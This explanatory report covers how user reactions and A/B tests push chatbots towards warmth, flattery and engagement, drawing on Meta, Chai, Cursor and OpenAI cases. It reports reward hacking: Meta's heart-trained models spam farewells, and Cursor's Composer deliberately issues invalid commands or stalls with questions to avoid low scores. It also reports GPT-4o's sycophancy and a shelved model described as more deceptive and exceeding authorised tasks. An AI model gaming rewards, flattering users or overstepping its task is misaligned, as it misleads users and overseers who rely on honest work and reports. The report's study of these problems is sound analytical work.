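When the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. When the chosen reply is 2 points ahead, the chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the chance nor the loss, so a single score means little on its own.

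Paired choices are better evidence than hearts about the quality of a reply, because both replies answer the same message. Hearts come from separate conversations, so a reward model trained on them may pick up the user's mood or the topic instead. Han and colleagues estimated how much accuracy is lost without pairs, using a public set of paired choices from Anthropic. They kept one reply from each pair at random, labelled it 1 or 0, and trained a reward model with binary cross-entropy. It was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than a model trained on complete pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. The test shows that missing pairs need not be a serious obstacle, but it is weaker evidence about hearts, which people may give out of habit or politeness.

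### How the scores change the chat model

The company then uses these scores in reinforcement learning. With nothing to restrain it, this process can end in strange text that scores well but that nobody would want to read. Companies therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is often the chat model as it was before this stage. Training then aims to maximise:

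average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's probabilities for replies differ from the reference model's. The number β sets how heavily that difference counts against the reward.

Suppose that the reference model answers a certain message warmly in a share q of cases, and that the reward model gives every warm reply b points more than every cool one. If x is the share of warm replies after training, the quantity to maximise is:

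b x − β [x ln(x/q) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − q))]

Setting its derivative with respect to x to zero gives:

x/(1 − x) = q/(1 − q) × exp(b/β)

The bonus therefore multiplies the odds of a warm reply by exp(b/β). If 20% of replies were warm at the start, the odds were 1 to 4, or 0.25. When b equals β, training multiplies those odds by about 2.72, to 0.68, so about 40% of replies are now warm.

| b/β | Odds multiplied by | If 5% were warm before | If 20% were warm before | If 50% were warm before |
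|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 8% | 29% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 13% | 40% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 28% | 65% | 88% |

The size of b depends on how strongly the reward model favours warmth and on how much weight the company gives that reward model. Because b appears in an exponent, doubling the weight squares the multiplier. The formula describes training that reaches the best possible balance of reward and penalty, but real training runs usually stop earlier. The formula also implies that a style the reference model never uses stays unused, however large the bonus.

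This kind of selection would have the same result even if a company retired every other model it offers, because the warm and cool replies all come from the same chat model. Training makes that model produce more of one kind and less of the other.

Meta's heart experiment used a simple form of the method, in which the chat model wrote four replies to each message and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one. If 20% of replies are warm and the reward model always scores them above cool ones, the top reply of four will be warm 59% of the time, because a cool reply can score highest only when all four are cool. Real reward models are less consistent, and the penalty limits how much their scores change the chat model.

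The penalty restrains a single round of training more than a series of rounds. If a company uses each new model as the reference for the next, the same bonus applies again, and a share that rose from 20% to 40% in one round will reach about 65% after two. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise Meta used for its social chatbots. The reference was a running average of the starting model and later ones from the same training process, so it moved part of the way with the model it was meant to restrain.

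### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a large Llama 3 model. All three used a weight of 0.7 for a helpfulness reward, based on expert annotators' choices, and 0.3 for a safety reward. They differed only in the weight for the heart reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The team randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the three versions and counted hearts over at least a million prompts for each.

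| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rate of heart reactions, compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 9.7% and 28% increases were small in absolute terms, from about 10 hearts per 10,000 messages to 11 and 13. The 28% increase is far too large to be chance. The 9.7% increase only just passed the usual threshold for significance, and it looks more certain than it is because the calculation treated every prompt as independent even though many came from the same people.

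The most visible change was in tone. The team found the optimised models' replies more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and an automatic classifier also rated them as more positive. Reply length changed by no more than 2%, so users were not simply favouring longer replies, though they may have valued something else that accompanies warmth. One reply that the reward model scored highly ended with "know you're loved". The reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and the team considered it useful only for tone and style.

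Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, the uses where they had also been most common in the training data. One would most expect people to bond with a chatbot in these settings, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone became more attached.

It does show that reactions to one message in a thousand can change a model's manner towards everyone. Users who had never given a heart also received the more cheerful replies, so a small group's feedback can affect people with different tastes.

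Helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, according to the paper. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. If the scores keep the scale on which the reward model learned them, the Bradley-Terry formula can convert the gaps between them into preference rates. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. Both declines are modest, but the paper's statement that its method maintained helpfulness fits the moderate version better.

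Both optimised versions also broke safety rules slightly more often than the baseline. The reward model tended to penalise refusals even when they were justified, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this penalty.

### Predicting reactions to other models

Before an optimised model reaches users, a company can use its reward model to predict how they will respond. Han and colleagues tested these predictions on ten earlier versions of Meta's assistant, none of them directly optimised for hearts. Each version answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the team averaged the reward model's scores for each version. Meta had also tested all ten on real users. The correlation between the average scores and the changes in how often users gave hearts in those tests was 0.95, where 1 would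 be a perfect straight-line relationship.

A reward model trained on past reactions could predict how users would react to other models, so a stored reward model could plausibly carry attachment-eliciting traits past a model's retirement.

With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99. All ten came from one company and were probably similar in many ways, so a very different successor might be harder to predict. Some may also have written replies that were in the reward model's training data.

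The reward model's predictions were also less accurate for the two models that the team had trained to score well on it. On average, it scored the moderate version 18% higher than the baseline and the aggressive version 33% higher, while hearts actually increased by 9.7% and 28%. This gap would be expected if the training raised scores partly in ways that did not please users.

Meta's other study suggests that a reward model may not stay useful for as long. Nie and colleagues trained a series of reward models on annotators' choices between pairs of replies. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 73% of September's comparisons but only 57% of October's. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In comparisons that annotators made during live chats, the model's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%.

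Both findings can be right. Predicting which of two replies one person will prefer is much harder than predicting the average reaction to thousands of replies, because individual quirks average out. A general liking for a cheerful tone could also last for years while finer preferences change with each version of the product. If so, old reward models would carry over broad traits such as warmth better than subtle ones. Neither study tested this directly.

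### Goodbyes and other shortcuts

Meta's models trained on users' affection said goodbye more often than the baseline and asked only about half as many follow-up questions, though such training might be expected to prolong conversations. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressively optimised version sometimes answered with a string of cheerful farewells. In another example, a reply that scored well on hearts responded to a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

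People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart in the training data. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and the chat model therefore learned to produce farewells. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

The word "bye" can explain only a small part of the rise in hearts, however. If each extra message containing it received hearts at twice the average rate, the increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would have raised the total number of hearts per message by only about 2%. Most of the aggressive version's 28% increase must have come from something else, most likely its warmer tone. Farewells that don't use the word may also have contributed.

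The heart signal therefore favoured affection but not time spent. In one of the paper's examples, a user said they were having a bad day. The baseline model asked what was on their mind, while the reply with the higher heart score offered encouragement and a list of places to get help. The second reply might please the user more in the moment, but the first is more likely to start a long, intimate exchange. Training on hearts could strengthen some attachment-eliciting traits, such as expressed affection, while weakening others, such as curiosity about the user.

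Thumbs-up reactions have similar problems. Nie and colleagues noticed that users often didn't react when a chatbot asked a clarifying question, then gave the final answer a thumbs-up. A reward model trained on those reactions favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot was thanking or flattering them, which taught the reward model to favour flattery. Some kinds of conversation also attract far more positive reactions than others, so the reward model could raise its accuracy by recognising a romantic role-play instead of judging the reply's quality.

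Han and colleagues suggested rewarding hearts only when a reply is also highly helpful, so that a farewell is rewarded only where it makes sense. They used a simpler fix themselves, trying several weights for the heart signal and finding that the repeated goodbyes did not appear at 0.1. A lower weight reduces the reward for a shortcut, but it also reduces any real improvement from the signal. It doesn't separate a shortcut from a warm tone that users really like, since both get more hearts.

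### Longer chats at Chai Research

Two years before Meta's paper, Chai Research published a method that relied mainly on whether people kept talking to a chatbot. The company runs an app in which chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) argued that the aim of a social chatbot is to be engaging, and that annotators are slow, expensive and not especially good at judging how engaging a chatbot is.

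The researchers inferred labels from the app's logs. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it, so the last reply in each conversation counted as a failure. The method worked better when a reply counted as engaging only if the user sent at least two more messages. In another version, a reply counted as a failure if the user asked the chatbot to regenerate it.

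The chatbot wrote four candidate replies each time, and the app displayed the one that the reward model scored highest. This is the simplest form of selection among one model's own replies, since the chatbot's weights never changed. In some tests, this method made conversations up to 70% longer.

Another trial compared three reward models over 30 days, each with its own group of new users. A fourth group talked to the same chatbot without a reward model.

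| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Longer conversations did not reliably lead to better retention. The reward model that lengthened conversations most produced the smallest retention gain of the three, half that of the model that barely lengthened them. The paper's summary links the 70% increase in length to the gain of over 30% in retention, but conversations in the group with that gain were only about 17% longer. Someone may keep typing because a reply confused or annoyed them, which would explain why a signal that also accounted for rejected replies worked better.

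Explicit ratings were less informative than user behaviour. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so a top rating carried little information. A reward model trained to predict top ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, while models trained to avoid the lowest ratings increased it by 9% to 10%. If almost all users of a product click "like", its developers may therefore learn more from the few complaints.

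The reward model also worked on Pygmalion, a chatbot the team had tuned it for only indirectly, through conversations with other bots. Pygmalion is a separately trained version of the language model underlying Chai's own chatbot, and its conversations were 16% longer than that chatbot's. Adding the reward model raised the gain to 54%, close to the sum of the separate improvements. Like Meta's correlation, this suggests that a reward model can remain useful after the chatbot whose users supplied its data is retired, although these two chatbots were closely related.

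Each tenfold increase in the number of training examples added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added about 5. This gives a company a reason to keep the conversations it has and collect more. Irvine and colleagues planned a "data flywheel", in which the latest conversations would train the chatbot and the reward model in turn, and the improved chatbot would attract more conversations to train on.

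### User signals in released products

Meta has since run such a flywheel on a large scale. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of its social chat model, eight of which Meta released to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. After each release, the company collected new conversations, updated its reward models and trained the next version. Its stated goal was engagement, meaning how many people used the chatbots and how much they used them.

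Most of the reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta also built reward models that predicted users' own behaviour, including hearts, thumbs-up, and whether a user replied within ten minutes. It judged these too easy to hack for direct use in reinforcement learning, so it used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up to help select training examples. A model wrote several replies to a real user's message, the reward models ranked them, and the next version was trained to imitate the best one. This weakens the influence of user reactions on the next version but doesn't remove it.

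Version 12 learned to score well on one reward model without becoming more engaging. That reward model, based on user traffic, rated version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, when the usual range was 50% to 65%. A second reward model, based on internal testing, did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta tried version 12 on real users, the number of people engaging hardly changed and use per person fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far too many emojis. Meta afterwards treated any preference rate above 65% as a warning.

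A separate experiment showed that style can spread without being rewarded. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not raise the score. The chat model's average use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. The team attributes this to the conversations used as prompts, because models tend to imitate the style of earlier turns. A successor trained on conversations with a warm predecessor might pick up some of the warmth in the same way, even if the company had deleted all the ratings. The experiment tested only emojis, but it suggests that the text of old conversations deserves as much attention as users' reactions to them.

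Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one with prompts from conversations with its latest model and the other with prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a trial with users, people used the first model 10.6% more on average than the second. A company that wants engagement therefore has a reason to rely on conversations with current users, which favours traits being selected again over their being carried over from old data.

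The cycle can run much faster than Meta's. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, collects users' responses to its Composer model, turns them into rewards and updates the weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Cursor announced this in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. In one test, users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and kept 2.3% more of the model's edits.

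Composer also learned shortcuts. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a bad score. Later it used clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward. Meta's heart-trained models produced too few clarifying questions and Cursor's produced too many, so the direction of the distortion depends on exactly what the company counts.

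Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacking easier to detect, because people trying to get work done soon notice when a model cheats. That is plausible for code, which either runs or doesn't, but less reassuring for companionship. Someone who enjoys flattery is unlikely to report it as a fault, and their approval will look the same in the data as approval of a good answer.

Disclosures about ChatGPT are less specific. Thumbs ratings help shape its models, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals" shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which Tangermann interpreted as a bet on engagement in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. Engagement measures were taking precedence in OpenAI's post-training, according to a report from The Information cited by The Decoder. The Decoder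 links this to ChatGPT's tendency to end replies with several suggestions for what to ask next, the opposite of the goodbyes in Meta's experiment. Neither account specifies which signals OpenAI used or how heavily it weighted them, and designers could have added the suggestions without any training on engagement.

OpenAI also pays people to rate replies from 1 to 7. According to Báo Gia Lai, the company's guidelines instruct them to watch for excessive flattery and for replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as a person with its own experiences and feelings. These ratings can counteract users' preferences within the same training run. A reward model trained on thumbs-up might raise a warm reply's score while one trained on these ratings lowers it, and the sign of b in the formula would depend on which model had more weight.

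## A/B tests and the choice of which version to release

A company could keep user feedback out of training and still let users shape its models by releasing whichever finished version users like best. Finished versions always differ a little, partly by design and partly by chance. If the company picks the version that does best in an A/B test, its choice affects every trait on which the versions differ, including traits nobody meant to change.

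### OpenAI's release process

OpenAI has said that, as of spring 2025, it ran several kinds of checks on a new version of a model before releasing it in ChatGPT.

| Check | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test prompts on maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it feels helpful and respectful |
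| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do with the model, plus its answers on topics such as suicide and health |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use among a small number of users |

The A/B test comes last, after OpenAI has run its safety checks and believes a version may be an improvement. At that time, the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious use. OpenAI used its tests for deception and factual errors mainly to track progress, and it had no release test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. A model that encouraged people to depend on it could therefore have passed every check required for release.

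Return visits were the pattern of use that mattered most to OpenAI, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, recalled that the hire was controversial because researchers there had cared about impressive demonstrations, not how many people used them. By April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

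OpenAI's spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return to ChatGPT when it is useful. That must be true of many users, but a return visit looks the same in the data whether someone wants help with a spreadsheet or misses the chatbot's company. The measure can therefore favour attachment even if nobody at OpenAI intended it to. In a lawsuit filed in October 2026, Arizona's attorney general alleges that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and draw people into spending as long as possible on it (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*). No court has ruled on the allegation.

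### The April 2025 update

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different recipe for improving its science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They picked the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety and tested those on users. A version that staff came to call HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

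Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers found the model slightly off, but says they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts say that OpenAI released HH because the people who had tried it liked it. Willison considered this the biggest mistake of the episode, since OpenAI had put its automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the vibe checks.

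OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising them too much. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it started to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

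HH's training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to ChatGPT's memory, and fresher data. Engineers had tested these changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's simpler explanation is that the company had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. The thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, but they may not have been its only cause.

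The new reward also made the A/B test less useful as a check. The test counted thumbs ratings, and training had just taught HH to earn them. A good result could mean that HH was more helpful or only that it was better at winning approval. To tell the two apart, OpenAI would have needed a measure that didn't depend on whether the user was pleased, such as a test of whether the model corrected people who were wrong.

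It is less clear why test users liked a model that caused such an outcry. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may enjoy flattery at first and tire of it within days. Or the people who complained may not have been typical. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, and most users may have continued to like it. If so, the A/B test had measured their preferences correctly, and OpenAI reversed the release because of public embarrassment and its own view of how its model should behave.

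### From HH back to GG

The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its behaviour as more balanced than HH's. But in a post quoted by Fortune, Altman had written that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the updates he meant. OpenAI could have restored an earlier version, but it chose GG because the March update had brought gains in maths, science and coding that it did not want to lose.

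Withdrawing HH therefore made ChatGPT less sycophantic but left much of the trait in place. Signs of it had appeared before HH's public release in late April. In March, Altman and other executives received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

A later comparison also suggests that much sycophancy remained. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version it kept, and acknowledges that system prompts affect a model less than post-training does. On a test where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 in August, while GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. OpenAI published no score for HH, so outsiders can't tell how large the drop from HH to GG was. The company may also have changed GPT-4o again between April and August.

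OpenAI's reason for keeping GG shows a general limit of choosing among finished models. A company has to accept or reject each version as a whole and cannot combine one version's mathematical ability with another's manners. A trait it dislikes can therefore survive because it comes with something valuable. To separate the two, the company has to go back to training.

### How much one choice can shift a trait

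Suppose a company has five candidate versions and releases the one with the best A/B result. We can see how this affects sycophancy by measuring both the A/B result and sycophancy in standard deviations from the candidates' mean. A standard deviation measures how widely the candidates typically vary. If A/B results follow a bell curve, the best of five will on average be 1.163 standard deviations above the mean.

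Suppose also that the correlation between the A/B result and sycophancy is 0.5. A version that is one standard deviation better in the test is then, on average, half a standard deviation more sycophantic. The expected shift from choosing the winner is the product of the two numbers:

expected shift = correlation × expected best of k = 0.5 × 1.163 ≈ 0.58

A version 0.58 standard deviations above average is more sycophantic than about 72% of the versions the same training process would produce. The shift grows quickly with the correlation but slowly with the number of candidates.

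| Number of candidates (k) | Expected best result | Shift if correlation is 0.2 | Shift if correlation is 0.5 | Shift if correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 1.49 |

The calculation assumes that the candidates vary independently, that sycophancy rises linearly with the A/B result, and that the company considers only that result. The inputs are also illustrative. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say only that OpenAI tested "a handful" of versions on users, and OpenAI has not published a correlation. How much users would notice a shift of 0.58 standard deviations depends on how much the candidates differ. If they are almost identical in tone, even a large shift by this measure would be too small to notice.

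Chance weakens the effect. If half the variation in A/B results came from which users happened to land in which group, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as 0.35, and the shift would fall to 0.41. The shift is an average, and in roughly a quarter of such choices the winner would be less sycophantic than the average candidate.

Repeated choices can produce a much larger shift. Suppose a company updates its model five times, and each new set of candidates varies around the last winner as widely as the first set did. After five rounds, the expected shift is 2.9 standard deviations. If the company then withdraws the fifth winner and restores the fourth, 2.3 of the 2.9 remain. This simplifies the return from HH to GG, since OpenAI may have chosen some of its earlier updates on other grounds, and its main reward signal worked in the opposite direction. But it shows why going back one version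 may undo little of the shift. Releasing the runner-up from the last test would not undo that round's shift completely either, because the second best of five is on average 0.5 standard deviations above the mean, which still gives a shift of 0.25.

Choosing one of a handful of versions selects for traits less precisely than a reward model does. However, an A/B test needs current users rather than stored data, so it works mainly through renewed selection.

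### What other criteria change

Companies consider criteria other than A/B results when choosing which version to release, and these can shrink or reverse the shift. The examples below keep the correlation of 0.5.

| How the company chooses | Expected change in sycophancy, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Users' favourite of 20 candidates | +0.93 |
| An unrelated test cuts 20 candidates to five, then users' favourite | +0.58 |
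| Best of five on the A/B result plus an unrelated score, equally weighted | +0.41 |
| Best of five on the A/B result minus a sycophancy score, equally weighted | −0.58 |
| A test blocks every candidate of above-average sycophancy, then users' favourite of five that passed | about −0.6 |

OpenAI's procedure in April 2025 was closest to the second example. Its tests of intelligence and safety reduced the number of versions that users could choose from, but did not measure sycophancy. The intelligence tests could still have raised or lowered sycophancy among the candidates before any user saw them, depending on whether the cleverer versions were more or less sycophantic. GG was better at maths and flattered users too much, but one version is not enough to establish a pattern.

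Only the last two procedures in the table lower sycophancy, and both require the company to measure it. In the last example, the five candidates that pass are on average 0.8 standard deviations below the original mean. Choosing the users' favourite among them reverses about a quarter of that reduction. A blocking test with a fixed limit can cap a trait, but if the company repeats the process many times, users' choices will tend to push the trait up towards the limit.

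### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI called the release of HH "the wrong call" and said the company, not its users, was responsible for interpreting feedback correctly. It promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to treat problems with personality, deception, reliability or factual accuracy as possible reasons to block the launch. Expert judgement or indirect measurements could be enough to block a launch even when A/B results looked good. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests, invite volunteers to try some models early, and describe the known limitations of even small updates.

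These promises address the specific failure well. Under the new rules, the Model Behavior team's unease would have been enough reason to hold HH back. But the promises still leave the decision to people who also want the product to grow, and by October 2025 Turley was asking staff for more daily users.

OpenAI also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when it collects and uses feedback. This should help against flattery that people tire of, but it may do little about attachment, which can make people more satisfied the longer they use a model. HH did well on both immediate reactions and daily return, and daily return already reflects more than the response to a single reply. Outside experts doubted that small corrections would be enough. One told Fortune (2025) that research suggests fully dealing with sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how companies develop and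 train models.

### How the rules have worked since

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first major test. OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy during training and used the scores as a reward signal. In early A/B tests, it also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies to real users and found 69% less than in GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paying users. If the company used the same scoring method for training and testing, these figures may somewhat overstate the improvement, because a model can learn to score well on a particular method. Even so, within four months OpenAI had gone from having no release test for sycophancy to training against it.

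The same A/B tests exposed ChatGPT users to GPT-5 before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the menu. People who were used to GPT-4o could therefore influence its successor, if OpenAI considered their reactions when choosing the final version.

About a week after launching GPT-5, OpenAI made it warmer because users had found it too formal. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman admits missteps in GPT-5 rollout as OpenAI pushes updates* (2025) reports that the model would now use phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start", and that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". OpenAI had kept its promise to announce small changes and check them. In the OpenAI forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, one developer complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in replies.

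The new test evidently allowed a model to become warmer as long as it did not become more sycophantic by OpenAI's measure. This rule is reasonable if the aim is honesty, but warmth is also one of the traits that elicit attachment. A company's models can therefore pass its sycophancy test at every release and still become easier to bond with because of user feedback.

A test for emotional reliance addresses the problem more directly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced a set of test conversations for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company was also testing for emotional reliance among users under 18, and that GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trains the model not to encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. The tests use deliberately difficult conversations,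 so they are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a major release for reasons other than malicious use. It is weaker evidence that the company would do so over flattery or attachment, because a model that misreports its own work causes problems for paying customers, who may like one that flatters them. OpenAI has not announced holding back any model for being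 too sycophantic.

GPT-6 Luna became the model for ChatGPT's free users in early October 2026. On 29 October OpenAI replaced it with a version meant to be more concise and to use less "excessively flattering language". The phrase is from the release notes, which Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* quotes in French. Either the checks before the launch had missed the flattery or OpenAI had not considered it serious enough to delay the release.

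The less flattering version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). Its score on a mental health test also fell, from 51.7 to 48.7. The drop in flattery may not have caused any of this, because the same update shortened replies, by about 12% on OpenAI's health questions. Still, OpenAI released the less flattering version despite these losses, whereas with GG it had accepted a sycophantic model to keep better maths and science. OpenAI published the losses but no figures on flattery, so outsiders cannot tell how much the update reduced it.

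## Whether user feedback favours the traits behind attachment

Ratings and A/B tests can pass a trait on only if users respond better to replies or versions that have it. Users do so for some of the traits behind attachment but not others, and different traits could be picked up by different kinds of feedback.

| Trait | Example | Feedback that could register it |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | A kind, informal tone | Ratings of single replies |
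| Validation | Telling users they were right | Ratings of single replies |
| Expressed affection | "I care about you" | Ratings, or whether the user stays |
| Self-disclosure | Talk of the model's own feelings or experiences | Ratings, mostly over several conversations |
| Memory | Bringing up something from last week | Trials that switch the feature on for some users |
| Persona stability | The same manner month after month | Continued use over a long period |

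These traits usually come together, so the most useful experiments change one and hold the others fixed.

### Validation

The evidence is strongest for validation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants rated the validating replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the validating AI more and rated their likelihood of using it again about 13% higher.

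The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of validation, because the alternative was disapproval, which some participants may have disliked. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint of the same research, reports that one chatbot in the live chats had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, while the other had instructions to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable.

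*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that included a neutral option. In it, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed impartial and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot tended to praise its objectivity. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, so a warmer manner is unlikely to explain the result.

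But users do not seem to want more validation than current models already give. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions, while the others were instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The two sycophantic versions scored about the same as the default, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time.

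Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, even found a slight dislike of extra sycophancy among 1,500 participants who consulted a chatbot about decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants found a deliberately more sycophantic version a little less useful and less enjoyable than the default, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These effects are tiny, and few people would look for companionship while making such decisions. The same participants, who did not know which model they had, were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o. The #Keep4o campaigners' preference for GPT-4o was evidently not typical of people doing tasks like these.

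Together, these experiments suggest that users will rate a company's next model lower if it validates them less, but only slightly higher if it validates them more. However, Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version may also have been cooler in tone, which could explain part of its penalty. Users also differ in how much they value validation. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users found its praise meaningless once they noticed that it would validate anything, while others said the validation had helped them.

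### Ratings of real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use rather than an experiment, in which participants know they are being studied. It used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, by their "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that did not fit their values. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of the stronger model's grades fell within one level of a human grader's.

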